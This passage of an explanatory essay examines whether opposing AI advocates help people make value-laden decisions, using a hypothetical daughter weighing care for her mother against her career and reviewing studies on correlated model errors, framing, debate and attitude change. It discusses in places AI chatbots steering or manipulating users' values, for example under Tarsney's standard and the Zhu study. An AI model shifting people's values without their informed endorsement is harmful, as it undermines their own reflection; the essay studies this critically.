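| Hossain and colleagues, picking the better answer | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Chen, a mixture of standard tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, a harder test | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Hidden Clones*, questions about images | 0.67 | 0.53 |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests that the systems share biases because companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes start from the same base models, and test against the same benchmarks. It also reports more encouraging research on software, in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. So some independence remains. Switching companies also costs Ruth almost nothing.

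Training on different data should do more to reduce shared errors, but none of these studies changed the data while holding everything else fixed. The nearest evidence comes from mixing strong and weak models. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between the leading models and the small downloadable ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent models, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the accuracy of majority votes rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while GPT, Claude and Grok voting as a group of three reached 93.3%. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group beat those three, 71.3% to 68.0%.

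A weak model may also lose a debate even when it has detected an error that the strong model missed. It would probably be more useful as a critic that lists objections for Ruth to check than as an advocate that has to win.

Open sources address false beliefs more directly. The accuracy of a care agency's current price list doesn't depend on what any model learned in training, so checking the list would correct the outdated figure that both of Ruth's advocates relied on. Rahman and colleagues gave both of their debaters reference sources to cite, which may partly explain why debates between two copies of one model still helped people. They did not run the same debates without sources, so we don't know how much the sources contributed, if at all. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding answers in sources, not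 from consensus. But a source helps only if someone thinks to consult it. Ruth's advocates won't look up what respite care costs if neither has considered it, even though it would give her regular weeks off.

Using a human advocate is the remedy most likely to bring different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, three such models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 2.1. The comparison is rough, because the human range comes from separate research with other questions, and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Both figures also measure correlation within a group, but Ruth needs to know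 how often a person shares a model's mistakes.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which discusses AI systems that do safety research, argues that shared data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than human work, and that AI mistakes often won't resemble human ones. The second point gives some grounds for optimism, because a person is then less likely to make the same mistake as the AI. But the person may also be less likely to spot it, since reviewers tend to look for the errors that people make.

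People are also slower than AI systems, so a friend arguing against an AI advocate would probably lose simply because the advocate could produce more arguments. Ruth would do better to show a friend both finished cases and ask what is missing. A friend who has had dinner with her family is quite likely to ask about her brother.

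## Questions of value, where no answer key exists

Suppose Ruth hears both advocates and decides to keep her job. Someone could check whether the advocates got the price of care right, but nobody can check whether her decision was right, because two people who agree on every fact might still choose differently if one cares more about her work. Nearly all the debate experiments measured accuracy, which doesn't apply to the part of the choice that depends on values, so judging whether Ruth reflected well requires another standard.

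### Four possible standards

One candidate is less swing, meaning that people's choices depend less on which side the adviser takes. But low swing doesn't show that people chose well. Swing would also be zero if everyone ignored the adviser or decided by coin toss. And swing describes a group of people, whereas Ruth decides only once, so she can't observe how often she would have decided differently.

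A second possible test is whether a decision fits the person's earlier values. Before consulting anyone, Ruth could write down how much she cares about her work, her mother's happiness and her own free time, and later check her decision against the list. This would show whether an adviser had talked her out of something she cares about. But it treats her first thoughts as the answer key, and reflection would have little point if it could never correct them. She may have put her mother's happiness first only because she grew up hearing that a daughter should.

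The same value can also support both choices. In *Value Poaching*, Nelson, Lecheler and colleagues ran an experiment with 503 people about whether to permit extreme anti-immigrant speech. Supporters and opponents of the speech both appealed to free expression and democracy. These appeals influenced whether people thought permitting or banning the speech would uphold those values, which in turn affected how much of it they would tolerate. In the same way, one of Ruth's advocates could argue that leaving her job is the loving thing to do, and the other that it would be kinder to give her mother a paid carer and a rested daughter. Whichever she chose, Ruth could sincerely say that she had acted out of love for her mother.

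Later approval is a third standard. In a few years Ruth will know much more about what it is like to live with her choice. Some of the Claude users in the study by Sharma and colleagues regretted messages they had been happy to send, so waiting can reveal things that immediate approval hides. But the choice may change the person who later judges it. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, alter what people want in ways they couldn't have foreseen. Ruth might therefore come to be glad of either choice, whether she spends those years caring for her mother or working on interesting projects.

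Suppose, for example, that 85% of people are later glad if they chose the option that suited them better, and 80% are glad if they chose the other one. If Ruth starts with even odds of having chosen well, her being glad raises the probability that she did to only about 52%. Regret is somewhat more informative, since it would lower the probability to about 43%, but it comes too late to help her decide.

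The last candidate is whether Ruth would reach the same conclusion if she heard the debate again with the other side speaking first, or with different models. She can check this now, without an answer key. However, a conclusion that rests on a bias all the models share would pass the test, and she can't hear the second debate as if she had never heard the first.

If the two options are about equally good for Ruth, small differences between debates could also lead her to different answers without anyone steering her. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues had AI systems debate each other over 131 relationship dilemmas while playing characters who differed in age, social class, ideology and other traits. The choice of characters affected both the debaters' first positions and the outcomes. These debates didn't involve people making their own judgments, but if human judgments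 vary in a similar way, requiring every possible pair of advocates to lead Ruth to the same answer would often leave her with none.

The standards can easily conflict. Suppose Ruth writes in January that her mother comes before her career. In February she hears a debate and decides to stay in her job. In March she hears the same debate in the opposite order and leans toward leaving. She stays anyway, and five years later she is glad. Her earlier values favour leaving, while her later approval favours staying. Her different responses to the two debates suggest that she hadn't finished reflecting in February. And if an experiment with several hundred other people had found that this kind of debate has a small swing, the researchers would have counted it a success before Ruth heard it.

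### What would she decide under ideal conditions?

Philosophers have often tried to settle such conflicts by asking what a person would value if she knew all the facts and thought clearly about them for as long as she liked. Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines this idea in *On the limits of idealized values*. Ruth can be idealised in many ways. One version of her might spend a year reading the diaries of family carers, another might spend it living with her mother, and a third might listen to a thousand AI debates. They could reach different conclusions, and it isn't clear what would make one of them the authority.

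If Ruth asks which version her idealised self would trust, she first has to choose an idealised self, which raises the same problem. Carlsmith doesn't conclude that reflection is worthless, and people can still trust some ways of reflecting more than others. But he thinks they eventually have to decide what to trust, because there may be no further fact to discover. If that's right, no experiment could measure how far an adviser moved Ruth from the single true result of her reflection, since there might be several or none.

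Christian Tarsney (2024) uses a less demanding standard in *Deception and manipulation in generative AI*. Under this standard, an AI system's statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, which means roughly that they are well informed and have time to think. The system doesn't need to intend anything, so the standard covers some influence that the definition of steering leaves out. The chatbots in *Deflecting the Value Compass* had no goal to pursue, but Tarsney's standard would still count their effect on people's stated values as manipulative if it led to choices that those people would reject after a week of well-informed thought.

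An experimenter could partly test this by giving one group ordinary advice and another a thorough file of facts and a week to study it. If the advised group chose very differently, the advice would look suspicious. Somebody would still have to decide what goes into the file, so Carlsmith's problem remains in a milder form. Tarsney's own proposals are strict transparency about AI-generated content and "defensive systems" that add context to an AI system's output. These resemble the disclosure label and the warden more than they resemble a second advocate.

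### When opposing messages cancel out

Opinions about policy have no answer key either, and political scientists have studied for decades how competing messages affect them. Much of this work is about frames, messages that emphasise one consideration over others. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) asked Americans whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. 85% said yes when the question first mentioned the importance of free speech, compared with 45% when it mentioned the risk of violence instead.

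That is a swing of 40 points from a few words. But when people heard both considerations, the frames largely stopped pushing opinion one way, and people tended to choose the side that fitted their broader principles. An experiment on government spending for the poor gave a similar result. This is probably the best evidence that opposition helps with questions of value, because it improved two of the four standards by reducing swing and bringing people's choices closer to their existing values.

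In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that this depends on the two messages being about equally persuasive. They tested adults and students with arguments about a plan to limit urban growth and about an extremist group's request to hold a rally. Other people had rated beforehand how persuasive each argument was. For the growth plan, the strong arguments were that it would protect open space and that it would have economic costs. The weak ones were that it would build a sense of community and that voters weren't competent to decide on it. Chong and Druckman then varied which arguments people read, how many, and how often.

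Two strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled out, leaving average opinion near that of people who had read neither. When people read a strong argument against a weak one, opinion moved toward the strong one. Repeating the weak argument made little difference, and in some cases a weak argument pushed people further toward the other side. Competition therefore changed the influence of framing without eliminating it. A strong argument here means one that people find persuasive, and it may still be misleading or false.

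Repetition had little effect in Chong and Druckman's study, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose with the number of claims. These findings may be compatible, because Chong and Druckman repeated one idea, while Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaders made dozens of different claims. Possibly a new claim can add some persuasive effect even when people can't tell whether it is true, while repeating a weak argument adds almost nothing. The settings also differed greatly, since Hackenburg and colleagues used conversations and Chong and Druckman used short texts.

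Opposing messages that "cancel out" do so only on average. Suppose 100 people in Ruth's position hear two opposing messages. Twenty who would have stayed decide to leave, and twenty who would have left decide to stay. The share who leave doesn't change, yet 40 people have reversed a major decision. Some may have understood their own values better, and others may have been swayed by a phrase. The average is the same either way, so Sniderman and Theriault's evidence about people's principles adds a lot to the evidence about swing.

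The effect of opposing messages also depends on their timing. *Dynamic Public Opinion* (Chong and Druckman, 2010) compared opposing messages that people received together with the same messages received days or weeks apart. Messages received together neutralised each other as before, but when they were separated, the most recent one usually had more influence because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who evaluated the information carefully as it arrived, however, had more stable opinions and gave extra weight to what they had read first.

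Timing could have a large effect. Suppose a message moves Ruth ten points toward its side and loses half its effect every week. If she hears both sides on the same evening, the effects cancel. If she hears the case for leaving two weeks before the case for staying, only 2.5 points of the first remain, and she ends up 7.5 points toward staying. So consulting one chatbot this month and another next month may protect her much less than a debate would. She can save both cases and reread them together before she decides, though a person who forms firm first impressions may still favour the one she saw first.

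### What happens when AI presents the other side

These experiments used short texts, and people mostly read what the researchers gave them, whereas Ruth can close the window. In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied what people do with that kind of freedom. Forty participants in a university laboratory explored eight controversial topics, such as universal basic income and a ban on TikTok in schools. For four topics they used a debate among AI characters, whom they could choose, edit or replace. For the other four they used a search tool that showed passages for and against in two columns. A camera tracked what they read.

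The debate had no detectable advantage over the search tool. After adjusting for how many characters were on each side, Shi and colleagues found that people spent 52% of their reading time on opposing arguments in the debate and 54% with the search tool. People moved slightly away from their initial beliefs with both tools, and the difference between the tools was well within chance. The study scored this movement by multiplying the change in a person's position by their confidence, and the average score for the debate was 0.40. For someone with a confidence of 4 out of 5, that is a tenth of one step on a five-step scale.

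The characters people chose may explain some of this. On average, they selected nearly one more character who agreed with them than who disagreed. Those who chose more opponents tended to change their beliefs more, although open-minded people might simply do both. The reading-time comparison also left out topics on which someone chose characters from only one side and so saw only that side, which is where a debate with selectable advocates fails most completely.

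Shi and colleagues also report a "buffering" effect. People more prone to confirmation bias spent less of their time on opposing arguments, and the debate seemed to weaken this pattern. The evidence is thin, because a result at least this strong would occur about 9% of the time on one measure of attention and 15% on the other even if the debate made no difference. The study used GPT-4 without a search for sources, so better advocates might hold people's attention longer. Neither tool was one-sided, so the study can't show whether opposing advocates are better than a lone one. It does suggest that two columns of ordinary search results may do about as well as a staged debate.

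Instead of watching a debate, Ruth could take part in one. For *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked 527 Americans to argue about political issues such as postal voting and drilling for oil. 469 people argued with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1, and 58 wrote an essay alone. Some had to defend their own view, while others had to argue against it. The chatbot opposed whichever side the person was defending, and either tried to win or looked for common ground. The conversations typically lasted about 16 minutes.

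Immediately after arguing with the chatbot, people who had defended their own view had moved further toward the other side than those who had played devil's advocate, by 0.20 standard deviations. If the changes follow a bell curve, the typical person in the first group moved further than about 58% of the second. The first group also became warmer toward people who disagreed with them. Classroom research had suggested the opposite, that arguing against one's own view makes people more open-minded. Zhu and colleagues think that many devil's advocates lost interest in reconsidering once a knowledgeable chatbot was eloquently defending what they already believed.

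The comparison roughly resembles swing, because the chatbot argued against participants' own views in one group and for them in the other. The measure is imperfect because the participants were also arguing, and people can persuade themselves by making a case. About 17% of those told to play devil's advocate also never did. Still, the simplest explanation is that people moved toward whatever the chatbot was arguing.

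Researchers who want to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans count such movement as a success, but someone worried about steering could see it as a warning, since its size doesn't show what caused it. The study used one AI partner at a time, so it didn't test two competing advocates.

Two of its other results bear on how to design such exercises. When people defended their own view, it made no significant difference whether the chatbot argued to win or looked for common ground, so hearing opposing reasons may matter more than having a contest. People who had played devil's advocate scored slightly higher two weeks later on a measure of taking other people's perspectives. Zhu and colleagues suggest that arguments people produce themselves may take time to affect their thinking. This result is tentative because it came from an exploratory analysis and only ten essay writers remained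 for comparison. If it holds up, Ruth might benefit from writing the case against her own leaning and then setting it aside for two weeks.

### Can mixed evidence harden people's views?

An older experiment raised the possibility that hearing both sides pushes people further apart. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. All read about two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. The researchers had invented both studies, and they varied which research method went with which result. Each group thought the study supporting its own side was better done. At the end, both groups said their original views had grown stronger.

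This would be a serious problem for debate, because the same balanced evidence had apparently pushed people's views further apart. Ruth leans toward leaving, so she might think the case for leaving is sensible and the case for staying is cold, and end up more certain that she should leave.

Later work has confirmed the first half of the result better than the second. In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, Arthur Miller and colleagues (1993) also found that people preferred evidence on their own side. But the hardening appeared mainly when people reported how their attitudes had changed, and not when the researchers compared attitudes measured before and after. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, by Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020), reports three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. Evidence tended to move people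 a little in the direction it pointed, whatever they had believed before, and there was no sign of a general backlash. The COVID-19 debates fit this picture, since people with mainstream views and sceptics became more accurate by about the same amount.

So a debate probably won't make most people's original views more extreme. But if people judge arguments by how well they fit what they already think, as the part of the 1979 result that has held up suggests, a debate may leave them where they were. That tendency is also a reason for Ruth to distrust her own report that a debate "really changed" her or "only confirmed" what she knew.

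### The case against making it a contest

A sceptic can accept all of this evidence and still think that a two-sided contest is a poor way to reflect on values. One reason is that it fixes the question in advance. "Should Ruth leave or stay?" makes her situation a choice between two options at one moment. Her real question might be how to care for her mother without coming to resent her, or whether she has been hoping for a respectable reason to give up engineering. Two excellent advocates could argue at length about leaving and staying without addressing either question.

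AI advocates may narrow the reasons people consider as well as the options. *Argument Collapse* (2026) reports that models given only a contested question kept making the same main argument, usually one that at least one human writer had also made. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, they converged on a single hedged position, and more varied prompts recovered only part of the range of human views. A model assigned a side would presumably hedge less, but it might still give Ruth the same standard case each time, and then her reaching the same conclusion in five debates would mean very little.

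A contest also suggests that the sides are roughly equal. In journalism, giving a fringe view the same space as a scientific consensus is called false balance. Derek Koehler (2016) tested its effect in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* He told people how many experts took each side of an issue. Even with those numbers, people who also read comments from both sides saw less difference between issues where the experts largely agreed and issues where they were split.

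On a question of value, one option may be stronger only for the person deciding. Reasonable people disagree about whether to leave work to care for a parent, so a balanced debate seems fair to the public. But if Ruth faces that choice and has dreaded Monday mornings for ten years, her own reasons may favor leaving, and a skilled advocate for staying could make the two options seem evenly matched.

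A debate also makes Ruth a judge of who argued better, but she needs to know what she can live with. She may learn more about that by living differently for a while than by listening. Mill thought people should try "experiments of living" as well as hear different opinions. Ruth could take a month's unpaid leave and spend it at her mother's house. By the end she would know things about her patience, and her mother's, that no advocate could have told her. She might never do this after a debate, because once she had reached a verdict she would feel she had finished.

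The sceptic's most damaging point is that somebody unmoved by a debate may be stuck. Suppose Ruth's family raised her to believe that daughters look after parents and sons don't. She hears two strong cases, they cancel out, and she goes back to what she was taught. She has never questioned the belief that settled the matter, yet all four standards would count this as a success. The debate had little swing, her decision fits her earlier values, she would probably reach it again with other advocates, and she may approve of it for the rest of her life.

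### How much of the objection can better design answer?

Some of the sceptic's points apply more to how people run debates than to opposition itself. Before anyone takes a side, Ruth could ask for a long list of options and add her own. She could allow advocates to concede points, so that a weak case can look weak. She could also ask each of them what she might try for a month before deciding. Koehler's result suggests that these measures would not fully remove a false impression of balance, and Ruth would have to remember to take them.

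The problem of being stuck needs a better measurement. A person who is settled, unlike one who is stuck, will change her mind when something she cares about changes. An experimenter could ask people beforehand which facts would matter to their decision, and then vary one of them. For example, half of those who said it mattered would learn that the mother gets on well with paid carers, and half that she can't bear them. The measure would be

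response to reasons = P(leave when the fact favours leaving) − P(leave when the fact favours staying)

It has the same form as swing, but here a higher number is better. The figures below are invented.

| Arrangement | Swing | Response to reasons |
|---|---|---|
| An adviser that argues one side | 45 points | 15 points |
| A debate that helps people weigh what matters | 10 points | 40 points |
| A debate that leaves people stuck | 10 points | 5 points |

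Swing alone doesn't distinguish the two debates. None of the experiments on framing or AI opposition described here reports both numbers for the same people, so we don't know which row real debates resemble. The measure is also limited by people's own view of what matters. If Ruth believes that only a daughter's duty counts, she won't list the facts that ought to make her doubt it. A friend's question about why her brother doesn't have the same duty could help her more than either measurement.

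Opposing AI advocates don't seem to be necessary on questions of value. A plain list of reasons on both sides did about as well as an AI debate in Shi and colleagues' small study, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiment a chatbot looking for common ground shifted people's views about as much as one trying to win. People can also test their values without arguing. Opposing advocates aren't sufficient either. The side with stronger arguments wins whether or not it should, the later message tends to win when the two arrive weeks apart, and both sides may be addressing the wrong question.

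Competing advocates do seem to help, mainly against the danger Sniderman and Theriault demonstrated, in which a person hears one consideration and forgets that she cares about another. They probably help most when the two cases are similarly persuasive and the person considers them together, along with her own options. It is uncertain how much of this applies to a decision like Ruth's. The framing experiments asked for opinions on rallies and land use, which people could give in a minute with nothing at stake for themselves. Ruth has thought about her mother for months, so a few sentences may sway her less than they swayed those respondents, but she has far more to lose if they sway her.
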